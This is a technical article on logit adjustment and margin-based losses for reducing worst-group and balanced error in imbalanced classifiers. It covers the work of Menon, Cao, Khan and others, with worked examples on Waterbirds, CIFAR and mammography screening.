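# Group-dependent logit adjustment for reducing worst-group error in classifiers

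## Logits, groups and worst-group error

Group-dependent logit adjustment is a method for correcting classifiers that do well on average but badly on some small part of their data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute a raw score, called a logit, for every class and pick the class with the highest score. The method adds an offset to each logit. The offset depends on the class and on some further property of the input, so it can raise a class's score relative to the others in settings where the network tends to miss that class. The idea is old in the statistics of rare classes, and Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) revisited it for neural networks in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. Its use for subgroups within a class is newer.

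### From logits to a decision

Write f_y(x) for the logit that a model gives class y for input x. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total over all classes k:

p_y(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Suppose a network that tells landbirds from waterbirds gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for landbird and 0.5 for waterbird. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, which normalize to probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so the network predicts landbird. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so adding 3 to both leaves them unchanged. Adding 2 to the waterbird logit alone raises the waterbird probability to 0.62 and changes the prediction to waterbird.

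During training the network needs a measure of how wrong it is on each example, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

ℓ(y, f(x)) = −log p_y(x) = log[1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k(x) − f_y(x))]

For the photograph above, the loss is 0.20 if the bird is a landbird and 1.70 if it is a waterbird. The right-hand form shows that the loss depends only on the margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the others. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training examples, counting every example equally.

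### Two datasets with rare groups

An attribute is a property of an example other than its class, and a group g = (y, a) is the set of examples that share class y and attribute value a. The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to include rare groups, as described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The class is the type of bird and the attribute is the background, which gives four groups. In the training set, 95% of each class appears against the matching background and 5% against the other.

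Of the 4,795 training images, 73% show landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 3.8% landbirds on water and 1.2% (56 images) waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two rare groups. Researchers call such a link between class and attribute a spurious correlation, because it holds for most of the data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird.

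Unlike in the training set, Sagawa and colleagues split each class of test images equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure. To report average accuracy, they therefore measure each group separately and weight the results by the groups' shares of the training set. The validation images, which are used to tune a method's settings, have the same even split. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed validation set would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. This warning is relevant to any method that picks its offsets on validation data.

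CelebA, the other common test, is a collection of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and the attribute is whether the person is male or female. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 training images (0.9%).

### Four ways to count errors

A group's error rate is the share of its members that the classifier gets wrong. Different ways of combining the group rates into one number can give very different results.

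- Average error weights each group's rate by its share of the data, P(y, a).
- Balanced error takes the error rate of each class and averages over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- Group-balanced error averages the rates of all groups with equal weight. With L classes and K attribute values it is the sum of the group rates divided by KL.
- Worst-group error is the highest rate of any group.

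The table below uses the real Waterbirds shares and invented error rates.

| Group | Share of data | Error rate (invented) | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.73 | 1% | 0.73 points |
| Waterbird on water | 0.22 | 5% | 1.10 points |
| Landbird on water | 0.038 | 20% | 0.76 points |
| Waterbird on land | 0.012 | 40% | 0.48 points |

The average error is the sum of the last column, about 3.1%. The class error rates are (0.73 + 0.76) / 0.768 = 1.9% for landbirds and (1.10 + 0.48) / 0.232 = 6.8% for waterbirds, and the balanced error is their mean, 4.4%. The group-balanced error is (1 + 5 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 16.5%, and the worst-group error is 40%. The group with the highest error rate contributes least to the average. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

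The balanced error is hardly more informative than the average in this example, because giving the two classes equal weight does not change the mix of backgrounds within each class. Waterbirds on water still outnumber waterbirds on land by about eighteen to one, and a correction that depends only on the class does not address this imbalance.

Group-balanced and worst-group error are more closely related, but they are not interchangeable either. If the error on landbirds on water fell from 20% to 4%, the group-balanced error would drop from 16.5% to 12.5%, but the worst-group error would not change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, design their training loss to maximise group-balanced accuracy, which is one minus the group-balanced error, hoping to reduce worst-group error too. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced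 and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, measure worst-group error directly and also report a fairness measure that compares error rates between groups.

The invented figures are close to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds in the standard way, and its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

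### Why standard training neglects rare groups

Part of the explanation is that groups contribute unequally to average error. On Waterbirds, one percentage point of error on landbirds on land adds 0.73 points to the average, about 61 times the 0.012 points added by one point of error on waterbirds on land. Reducing error on landbirds on land by one point therefore lowers the average even if it raises error on waterbirds on land by 60 points.

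The same ratio also affects a classifier whose probabilities are all correct. Suppose that a network has learned the true probability of each class given the image, and that the background is always visible. Among birds on land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 61 to 1. An image with a land background must therefore be more than 61 times as typical of waterbirds as of landbirds before "waterbird" is the more likely class. Images of blurred or half-hidden birds will rarely meet this threshold. The network minimizes average error by choosing the more likely class, so it labels nearly all of these doubtful images as landbirds, including those from the rare group, waterbirds on land.

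A trade-off between groups during training cannot fully explain worst-group error, because large networks often make no errors in training. The ResNet50 with 60.0% test accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same kind of network with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it could no longer fit every training image. The trade-off then returned. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

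Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, name two mechanisms behind the failure. In statistical skew, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, leads the network to learn easy cues such as the background first, and the network keeps relying on them until training has run for a very long time. In geometric skew, standard training pushes towards equal margins for both groups, but a classifier needs a much larger margin on the rare group than on the common one to perform well on new data. Loss weighting, the obvious remedy, multiplies the loss of rare examples by a larger factor. Kini and colleagues point out that it fails in large networks when training continues past zero training error.

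### A case from breast screening

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, but performance gaps between groups also occur in commercial products. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 screening mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The program gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100 and is meant for use alongside radiologists. The researchers simulated using it alone, flagging every mammogram that scored at or above a threshold. Here the class is cancer or no cancer, and the attribute is the make of the X-ray machine.

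With a single threshold of 23 for all machines, the program flagged 83.8% of the cancers. It flagged 90.5% of those on Siemens and GE images, missing 9 of 95, but only 65.7% of those on Philips images, missing 12 of 35. Among women without cancer, the false alarm rate was 4.6% on Philips machines and above 22% on the other two. Both differences arose because Philips images got lower scores overall, with a median of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE.

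An offset can undo a shift of this kind. When Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold for Philips images to 16, the program caught 77.1% of the cancers there, with a false alarm rate of 8.0%. It still did much worse on Philips images than on those from other machines, so a shift in the scores was only part of the problem. The researchers suspect that the program had too little training on Philips images. An executive of the manufacturer told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has published no details, and differences in image quality could also play a part. With 35 cancers, the 65.7% could plausibly be anything from 48% to 81%. The study also chose its thresholds on the same mammograms that it used to judge them, which probably makes the separate thresholds look somewhat better than they are.

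*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern among patients of different ages, sexes and races. A model may rank sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every group, yet over-diagnose some groups and under-diagnose others when the same threshold is used for all.

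It is hard to say how common such gaps are. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products and found only 77 that gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the results for it. They also calculated how far a subgroup's rate could fall below the overall rate. If a product finds 84% of cases overall and women are 47% of the patients, its rate for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, if all the missed cases were in women. As evidence against such gaps, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no notable differences between an AI reader and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. But the human reader may well have the same weaknesses as the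 AI, and some of the subgroups contained few cancers.

### Where an offset can enter, and what one must know

One way to use an offset is to train the model as usual, then add the offset to its logits before picking the highest. With two classes, this is the same as moving the decision threshold, which is what the separate setting for Philips machines did.

One can instead make the adjustment in the training loss, with the opposite sign. For example, after training one might add 2 to the waterbird logit of every image with a land background, but in the loss one subtracts 2 from that logit. This increases the loss on waterbirds on land, and training can reduce it only by raising the network's own waterbird logit for such images. One leaves out the subtraction at prediction, so the raised logit remains.

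Which of these is feasible depends on what is known about the groups in training and at prediction. The class is given for every labelled training example but is never available at prediction, because it is what the classifier has to predict. The attribute may or may not be known at each stage.

Sagawa et al. and Kini et al. assume that the attribute is known for every training example but not when the finished model is used. An offset in the loss fits this situation because it is needed only during training. Liu et al. do not have the attribute in training either, so they estimate it from the outputs of a second network, deliberately trained to rely on the easy correlation. Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, keep standard training and then give each attribute value its own threshold. This requires the attribute, or a good guess at it, for every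 new input. A hospital that buys a finished program, for example, cannot change the training loss, but it knows which machine took each image, so it could set a threshold for each machine.

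## Margins for rare classes: Khan et al. and Cao et al.

Researchers first chose offsets by class, not by group, because they were concerned with rare classes, such as uncommon skin tumours or coral species. In this early work, the offset is a margin that keeps the loss high until the correct logit exceeds the others by an extra amount, which is larger for rare classes.

### A cost inside the softmax

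Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2015), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data*, multiplied each exponential in the softmax by a positive number that they called a cost. (The journal version is from 2018.) For a training example of class y, the probability of class k becomes

p_k(x) = ξ_{y,k} exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j ξ_{y,j} exp(f_j(x))

Each cost ξ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and if all the costs equal 1, the result is the ordinary softmax. Because ξ exp(f) = exp(f + log ξ), multiplying the exponential by ξ is the same as adding log ξ to the logit. A cost of 0.1, for example, lowers a logit by 2.3. Khan and colleagues use the costs only in training, so the costs act as offsets in the loss. The word "cost" is a little misleading, because the decision boundary moves in favour of the classes with low costs.

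Loss weighting is a different operation because its factor is outside the logarithm. A scale factor differs from both because it multiplies the logit itself. Khan et al. also gave versions of their method for squared error and hinge loss, in which the cost does act as a scale factor, but they reported results only for cross-entropy.

To avoid setting the costs by hand, Khan and colleagues learn them along with the network. All costs start at 1. Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), the procedure holds the network fixed and moves the costs a little towards a target, then holds the costs fixed and trains the network as usual. The target combines the class frequencies, how often the network currently confuses each pair of classes, and how close the two classes are in the network's internal features. Khan and colleagues accept a change in the costs only if it lowers the error on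 a validation set, which is about 5% of the training data, held out from training.

Let h_y and h_k be the shares of the correct class and of some other class. The frequency part sets the target cost to h_y for the correct class and to the larger of h_y and h_k for the other. If the correct class is a hundred times rarer than the other, the implied margin is log(h_k/h_y) = log 100, or about 4.6. If the correct class is more common, both costs equal h_y and there is no extra margin.

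Khan and colleagues compared an 18-layer network trained in this way with the same network trained on the ordinary loss. In CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, they cut the odd-numbered classes to 10% of their training images and left the test set balanced. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 60.1% with the costs, and from 53.8% to 59.8% when they cut the even-numbered classes instead. With balanced training data, accuracy was 65.2% with or without the costs. On data that were already imbalanced, overall accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.2% for five types of skin lesion and from 66.1% to 68.6% for coral images. The average of the per-class accuracies rose more, by 9.5 and 11.8 points. Their comparisons with resampling are less informative, because the resampled classifiers used fixed features from a pretrained network, while the cost-sensitive network could adapt its features.

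When Khan and colleagues fixed the costs at values based on class frequency, most of the benefit disappeared. Accuracy on the imbalanced CIFAR-100 was 55.2%, hardly better than with no costs. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, it was 76.2%, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary loss. They concluded that good costs cannot simply copy the class frequencies. But four years later, Cao and colleagues got good results with margins that depend only on the number of examples in each class.

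### The fourth-root rule

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from a bound on the error that a classifier makes on new data. Let n_j be the number of training examples in class j, and let γ_j be the smallest margin of any of them. With high probability, up to constant factors,

error of class j ≲ (1/γ_j) √(C/n_j) + log n / √n_j

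where n is the total number of examples and C measures how complex the family of models is. The margin acts as a buffer. A new example usually differs somewhat from those seen in training, and a wide buffer makes it less likely to land on the wrong side of the boundary. With few examples it is harder to tell how far a class extends, so a rare class needs a wider buffer for the same guarantee. Earlier bounds of this type used only the smallest margin over all classes and the total number of examples, so they could not help anyone decide how to divide the margin between classes.

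This form of the bound assumes separable data, meaning that the model classifies every training example correctly. The full version has another term, the share of training examples in class j whose margin is smaller than γ_j, which is zero on separable data. Cao and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that large networks often fit their training data, as the ResNet50 did on Waterbirds.

For two classes, the division of the margin that minimises the bound on balanced error has an exact answer. The second term of the bound does not depend on the margins, and C is common to both classes, so what remains to minimise is

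1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

Both margins depend on the network's weights in complicated ways. But adding a constant to one logit shifts the boundary, and this takes from one margin exactly what it gives to the other. One can therefore treat the sum γ₁ + γ₂ = β as fixed. Substituting γ₂ = β − γ₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives

1/(γ₁²√n₁) = 1/(γ₂²√n₂), and hence γ₁/γ₂ = (n₂/n₁)^(1/4)

Each class's margin is proportional to n^(-1/4), where n is the number of training examples in that class. The fourth root comes from two square roots. The bound already contains the square root of n. The second square root comes from solving for the margin, because the benefit of increasing a margin slightly is inversely proportional to the square of its current size.

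If a common class has 5,000 examples and a rare one has 50, their sizes differ by a factor of 100, but the ratio of their margins is only 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. The table compares three ways of dividing a total margin of 1.

| Division of the margin | Rare margin | Common margin | Rare term | Common term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.283 | 0.028 | 0.311 |
| Proportional to n^(-1/4) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.245 |
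| Proportional to 1/n | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.143 | 1.428 | 1.571 |

The fourth-root rule lowers the sum by about a fifth compared with equal margins. Margins fully proportional to rarity would make the sum five times as large as it is with equal margins, because the boundary would lie very close to the common class.

Cao and colleagues point out some of the gaps in the derivation. The bound may not be tight, so the margins that minimise it need not minimise the error. If the error shrank in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, as it may for some large networks, the optimal margins would be proportional to n^(-1/3), and the ratio in the example would be 4.6. Cao and colleagues also apply the rule to more than two classes without deriving it for that case.

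Like any correction by class, the rule also does not depend on attributes. On Waterbirds, it would make the margin for waterbirds 1.35 times the margin for landbirds, whatever the background.

### The LDAM loss

To encourage these margins in training, Cao and colleagues subtract a class-dependent number m_y from the correct logit in the cross-entropy:

ℓ(y, f(x)) = −log [ exp(f_y(x) − m_y) / (exp(f_y(x) − m_y) + Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k(x))) ], with m_y = c / n_y^(1/4)

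They call this the label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM. In the notation of Khan and colleagues, it amounts to a cost of exp(−m_y) on the correct class and 1 on all others. The costs are now fixed, apart from one constant c that sets the overall size.

A network could satisfy any such margin by multiplying all its logits by a large number. Cao and colleagues prevent this by scaling the last layer's inputs and its weight vectors to length 1, which keeps each logit between −1 and 1. They choose c so that the largest margin is 0.5 (0.3 on their largest dataset). For classes with 50 and 5,000 examples, the margins would be 0.5 and 0.16.

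They expected the margin to work alongside loss weighting and make up for its weakness on separable data. But Kini and colleagues later showed that, in linear models, additive margins also lose their effect if training goes on long enough.

### Deferring the weights

Cao and colleagues' second proposal concerns when to apply loss weights. The usual practice is to weight each example by the inverse of its class size from the start of training. When class sizes are very unequal, this can make training unstable. It also seems to produce worse internal features. They trained networks with standard training, loss weighting and resampling, and stopped each one before the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was due to drop. They then fitted a new linear classifier to each network's features on balanced data. The features from standard training gave the best results.

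Cao et al. therefore use deferred re-weighting: they train without class weights at first and turn them on only after the learning rate has dropped, at epoch 60 of 90 on the iNaturalist dataset. The steps are small by then, so the second stage mostly moves the decision boundary and changes the features little. They say they cannot fully explain in theory why this works so well.

The table gives their error rates in percent. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training sets, the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. Class sizes decline gradually in the long-tailed versions, while in the step version half the classes are large and half are small. iNaturalist 2018 is naturally imbalanced and has 437,513 training photographs in 8,142 classes. All the validation sets are balanced, so these figures are balanced errors.

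| Training | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.64 | 36.70 | 61.68 | 42.86 |
| Standard, deferred weights | 25.14 | 28.40 | 59.34 | 36.27 |
| LDAM | 26.65 | 33.42 | 60.40 | 35.42 |
| Equal margins, deferred weights | 24.94 | 27.67 | 59.49 | – |
| LDAM, deferred weights | 22.97 | 23.08 | 57.96 | 32.00 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the schedule alone reduces error more than the margin alone, so comparing only the first and last rows overstates the effect of the fourth-root rule. The row with equal margins is the best evidence that the margin also contributes. Giving every class the same margin hardly improves on deferred weights without margins, while making the margins depend on class size lowers the error by a further 1.5 to 4.6 points. This supports larger margins for rarer classes, but justifying the exponent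 of one quarter specifically would require a comparison with other exponents.

The theory covers two classes, and Cao and colleagues also ran a two-class experiment. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a network to tell positive from negative. Standard training misclassified 70.8% of the negative reviews and 2.9% of the positive ones. Using weights from the start of training gave errors of 42.1% and 5.2%. LDAM with deferred weights had lower errors than this on both classes, at 30.8% and 4.9%.

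### Is the loss aimed at the right target?

Menon and colleagues object that the LDAM loss is not Fisher consistent for balanced error. A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it on unlimited data, with an unrestricted model, also minimises the target error. To minimise balanced error with two classes, a classifier must predict the rare class whenever its probability given the input exceeds its prior π, which is 1% for a class that makes up 1% of the data.

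They give an exact condition for two classes. Without loss weights, and with margins m_r for the rare class and m_c for the common one, the loss is consistent only if

s(m_r) / s(m_c) = (1 − π)/π, where s(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

With 50 rare and 5,000 common examples, the right-hand side is 100. LDAM margins are always positive, so both values of s lie between 0.5 and 1, and their ratio is always below 2. For margins of 0.5 and 0.16, the ratio is 1.15. On unlimited data, an unrestricted model that minimised this loss would predict the rare class only when its probability exceeded about 46%, which is close to the 50% of standard training and far from 1%.

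Menon and colleagues also tested this on 10,000 artificial training points drawn from two overlapping clusters, with 5% of the points in the rare class. The LDAM margin left the boundary short of the best position, while their own offset, which depends on the logarithm of the prior, brought the boundary close to it.

Menon and colleagues themselves acknowledge that Cao and colleagues proved their bound for a different situation, in which a two-class model perfectly fits a finite training set. If the classes do not overlap, every input belongs to one class with certainty, and thresholds of 1% and 46% lead to the same decisions. Consistency then allows the boundary to lie anywhere in the gap between the classes, while the margin rule determines where in the gap to put it.

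So the disagreement is about why rare classes have high error. If the main reason is that a few examples represent the class poorly, the bound is relevant. If the main reason is that the classes overlap and the classifier assigns ambiguous examples to the common one, the loss needs a much larger correction than LDAM provides. Fitting the training data perfectly doesn't show which reason is right, since a large network can also fit overlapping classes. In practice, both probably contribute. When Menon and colleagues added an n^(-1/4)-type margin to their offset, error on iNaturalist fell from 33.64% to 31.56%, but on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it rose from 48.89% to 51.25%.

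### What remains of the rule

Later researchers have changed the fourth-root rule for margins more than the form of the loss, and several replaced the class counts with another measure. Khan, Hayat and colleagues (2019), in *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty*, had already set margins by how uncertain a network is about each class. (This is the Khan paper that Menon and colleagues cite, and it is separate from the one on learned costs.) *Class Uncertainty* (2023) puts a similar measure into the LDAM loss, so a class can get a large margin for being hard rather than small. Kang, Vu and Yoo (2022), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Maximum Margin Loss*, tested other margins but kept the training schedule of Cao and colleagues.

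The exponent is more disputed. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) calculated the errors directly instead of bounding them, for two Gaussian clusters with so many dimensions that the training data are separable. They agree that unequal margins are crucial, because with equal margins the error on the rare class approaches 100% as the class becomes rarer. They also confirm that changing the ratio shifts the boundary without turning it, as the derivation of Cao and colleagues assumes. But they find that the best ratio for balanced error grows roughly as √(1/π), which is about 10 for a hundredfold imbalance, compared with 3.2 under Cao and colleagues' exponent. They suggest that older bounds may be too cautious because they ignore how the data are distributed. Under extreme imbalance, they find that equal margins suffice if the classes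 are far enough apart, and that no ratio does much better than guessing if the classes are too close.

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Scales*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory for two classes and separable data, margins should grow with class size, as n^(1/3), so the class with 5,000 examples would get a margin 4.6 times that of the class with 50. They attribute the conflict to different targets, since they minimise the ordinary average error and Cao and colleagues minimise the balanced error. The algebra supports this explanation, because weighting each class's term in the expression of Cao and colleagues by the class's share of the data makes the optimal margins proportional to n^(1/4), which gives the common class the larger margin. Anyone who uses the fourth-root rule is therefore choosing to count errors on rare classes for more than their share of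 the data.

Cortes and colleagues also tested LDAM, on test sets with the same imbalance as the training sets. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with a hundredfold imbalance, accuracy was 70.1% with standard cross-entropy, 70.4% with LDAM and 71.5% with their method. The difference between cross-entropy and LDAM is about the size of the variation between runs. They chose their method's margins by cross-validation, so its higher accuracy is not direct evidence for an exponent of one third.

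## The log-prior offset of Menon et al.

Cao and colleagues derived their margins from an error bound. Menon and colleagues instead worked out which classifier would have the lowest balanced error if every probability were known exactly, and derived their offset from it.

### The derivation from Bayes' rule

Let P(x | y) be the probability of input x among the members of class y, and let h(x) be the class that a classifier picks for x. Written as a sum over inputs, the balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error) for L classes is

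(1/L) Σ_x P(x | h(x))

Each input contributes one term, and the classifier can choose each term separately, so the best choice for x is the class with the largest P(x | y). The priors do not appear in this rule, so making a class rarer does not change the best classifier as long as P(x | y) stays the same.

Standard training estimates a different quantity, P(y | x), the probability of the class given the input. Bayes' rule connects the two:

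P(y | x) = P(x | y) π_y / P(x), and hence P(x | y) = P(x) · P(y | x) / π_y

P(x) is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the choice. To find the class with the largest P(x | y), one divides each class's predicted probability by its prior. If the logits give the true probabilities, so that P(y | x) is proportional to exp(f_y(x)), this is the same as subtracting log π_y from each logit:

h(x) = the class y with the largest f_y(x) − log π_y

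Suppose that two classes have priors of 0.95 and 0.05, and that a model gives the rare class a probability of 0.2 for some input. Standard prediction picks the common class. Dividing by the priors gives 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the rare class and 0.8/0.95 = 0.84 for the common one. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.83 and 0.17, so the prediction switches to the rare class. In logits, the common class started ahead by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the adjustment adds 3.00 to the rare class and 0.05 to the common one. Only the difference between these offsets, 2.94, affects the prediction. Offsets multiply the odds between two classes by the exponential of that difference, as *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) spells out, so here the odds of the rare class increase by a factor of 19.

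This input still has a 0.2 chance of belonging to the rare class, even though its adjusted figure is 0.83. The adjusted classifier labels every such input rare, so out of a hundred it gets the 80 common ones wrong. This gives a lower balanced error than labelling them all common, because each rare example counts 19 times as much as a common one and the 20 rare examples therefore outweigh the 80 common ones.

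With two classes, this is the earlier threshold rule with the threshold set to the rare class's prior, here 5%. Menon and colleagues credit King and Zeng (2001), who wrote on logistic regression for rare events, with using the correction for stratified samples. They also cite Provost (2000) for two classes and Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) for more than two. They add a tuning parameter τ, a version of the offset for the training loss, and a theorem about which losses are consistent.

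### After training or in the loss

The first version leaves training alone and predicts the class with the largest

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where τ is a positive number, normally 1. The second version puts the offset into the cross-entropy with the opposite sign:

ℓ(y, f(x)) = −log [ exp(f_y(x) + τ log π_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x) + τ log π_k) ]

After training with this loss, one predicts the class with the largest f_y(x) and adds nothing.

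To see that the two are the same rule, define g_y(x) = f_y(x) + τ log π_y. The adjusted loss on f is the ordinary cross-entropy on g, so training makes g an ordinary model of P(y | x). Predicting from f means predicting from g_y(x) − τ log π_y, which is the first version. With τ = 1 and unlimited data, the minimum is at

f_y(x) = log P(y | x) − log π_y + C(x)

where C(x) is the same for all classes. The network has learned the corrected logits directly.

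It is therefore a mistake to train with the adjusted loss and then subtract the log-priors again. In the example, the second subtraction would raise the rare class from 0.83 to 0.99. The threshold on the true probability would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, and the classifier would assign nearly every doubtful input to the rare class.

For convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, putting the offset in the loss is exactly equivalent to applying it after training. A neural network's training problem is not convex, and Menon and colleagues expect the offset in the loss to lead to a different solution. Applying the offset after training has the practical advantage that one can change it without retraining.

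### What τ does

The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities are right, but large networks are often overconfident because their logits are too far apart. Subtracting τ log π_y from the logits gives the same decisions as dividing the logits by τ and then subtracting log π_y, so a τ above 1 in effect shrinks the logits before the correction. Dividing logits by a constant is a standard way to calibrate a model, that is, to make its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

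Suppose the network in the example doubles every gap between logits. An input with a true rare-class probability of 10% should go to the rare class, because 10% exceeds the prior of 5%. But the network gives it a probability of only 1.2%, which is a logit gap of −4.39. With τ = 1 the offset adds 2.94, so the classifier still predicts the common class, and it predicts the rare class only if the true probability of that class exceeds 18.7%. With τ = 2 the offset adds 5.89, and the threshold returns to 5%.

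Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by measuring calibration on held-out data, or keeping τ = 1 and using a training method that gives better-calibrated probabilities. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, say the method requires calibration and find that adjusted models are not calibrated by default. They find that mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, improves both calibration and accuracy. Mixup leaves the class priors unchanged, so the offset remains valid.

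They also interpret τ differently. For a calibrated model, τ determines the class mix for which the classifier is best, with each class's share proportional to π_y^(1−τ). At τ = 0 this is the training mix, at τ = 1 all classes are equally common, and at τ = 2 the priors in the example are swapped. If the future class mix is known, one can instead add log(new prior/training prior) to each logit. If the rare class will make up 20% of future inputs, its probability in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.54, rather than to 0.83 as it does with τ = 1.

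We cannot tell from a tuned value of τ whether it has corrected overconfidence or changed the target. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* that the logit-adjusted loss is inconsistent for balanced error at any τ other than 1. This does not rule out tuning τ after training to correct probabilities that are already wrong.

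### Which weights and margins are consistent

Menon and colleagues place their loss in a wider family, the pairwise margin loss:

ℓ(y, f(x)) = α_y log[1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(Δ_yk + f_k(x) − f_y(x))]

Here α_y is a loss weight and Δ_yk is the margin by which the logit of class y should exceed that of class k. Theorem 1 states that, for any positive numbers δ_y, the loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error if

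α_y = δ_y/π_y and Δ_yk = log(δ_k/δ_y)

The proof combines two effects. Margins of this form are the same as adding log δ_y to each logit in the loss, so at the minimum the learned logit is lower by log δ_y. Loss weights have the same effect as changing the class shares in the data, which multiplies P(y | x) by α_y, up to rescaling. Together they give

f_y(x) = log[P(y | x) α_y/δ_y] + C(x) = log[P(y | x)/π_y] + C(x)

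The δ's cancel, leaving the rule for balanced error. Setting every δ_y to 1 gives ordinary loss weighting by 1/π_y with no margins. Setting δ_y = π_y gives the log-prior loss, with equal weights and margins of log(π_k/π_y). Some mixtures of the two are also consistent. For a τ other than 1 in the loss, weights of π_y^(τ−1) restore consistency.

The table applies this to priors of 0.95 and 0.05. The last column is the true probability above which the rare class wins.

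| Loss | Weights (rare, common) | Margins (rare, common) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 50% |
| Loss weighting | 20, 1.05 | 0, 0 | 5% |
| Log-prior offset | 1, 1 | 2.94, −2.94 | 5% |
| Mixture, δ_y = √π_y | 4.47, 1.03 | 1.47, −1.47 | 5% |
| Full weights and full offset | 20, 1.05 | 2.94, −2.94 | 0.3% |

The last row repeats the mistake of correcting twice.

The LDAM margins of Cao et al. do not fit Theorem 1. The theorem requires Δ_yk = −Δ_ky, so a positive margin for the rare class over the common one must come with an equal negative margin in the other direction, but in LDAM both are positive. With three or more classes, LDAM also fails because its margin depends only on the correct class, which the theorem allows only if all the δ's are equal and every margin is therefore zero. Although the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, the exact condition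 given earlier for two classes also excludes LDAM.

Offsets and loss weighting are both consistent, so consistency is not a reason to prefer offsets. Any such reason has to come from how the two methods behave with finite data and real networks.

### Tests on artificial and real data

In the two-cluster test, where the LDAM boundary was suboptimal, the derivation's premises all hold approximately. The clusters have equal spread and are centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the best boundary for balanced error is the line through the origin halfway between them. The true log-odds of the rare class are a linear function of the input minus log(0.95/0.05). A linear model can represent this exactly, and the offset removes the constant, which moves the boundary to the origin. If the variance is 1 in each direction, standard training with unlimited data misclassifies 35.5% of the rare points and 0.7%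 of the common ones. This gives a balanced error of 18.1%, compared with 7.9% for the best boundary. Over 100 repetitions, Menon and colleagues found that the adjusted loss came close to the best possible error, as did applying the offset after training, with a suitable τ.

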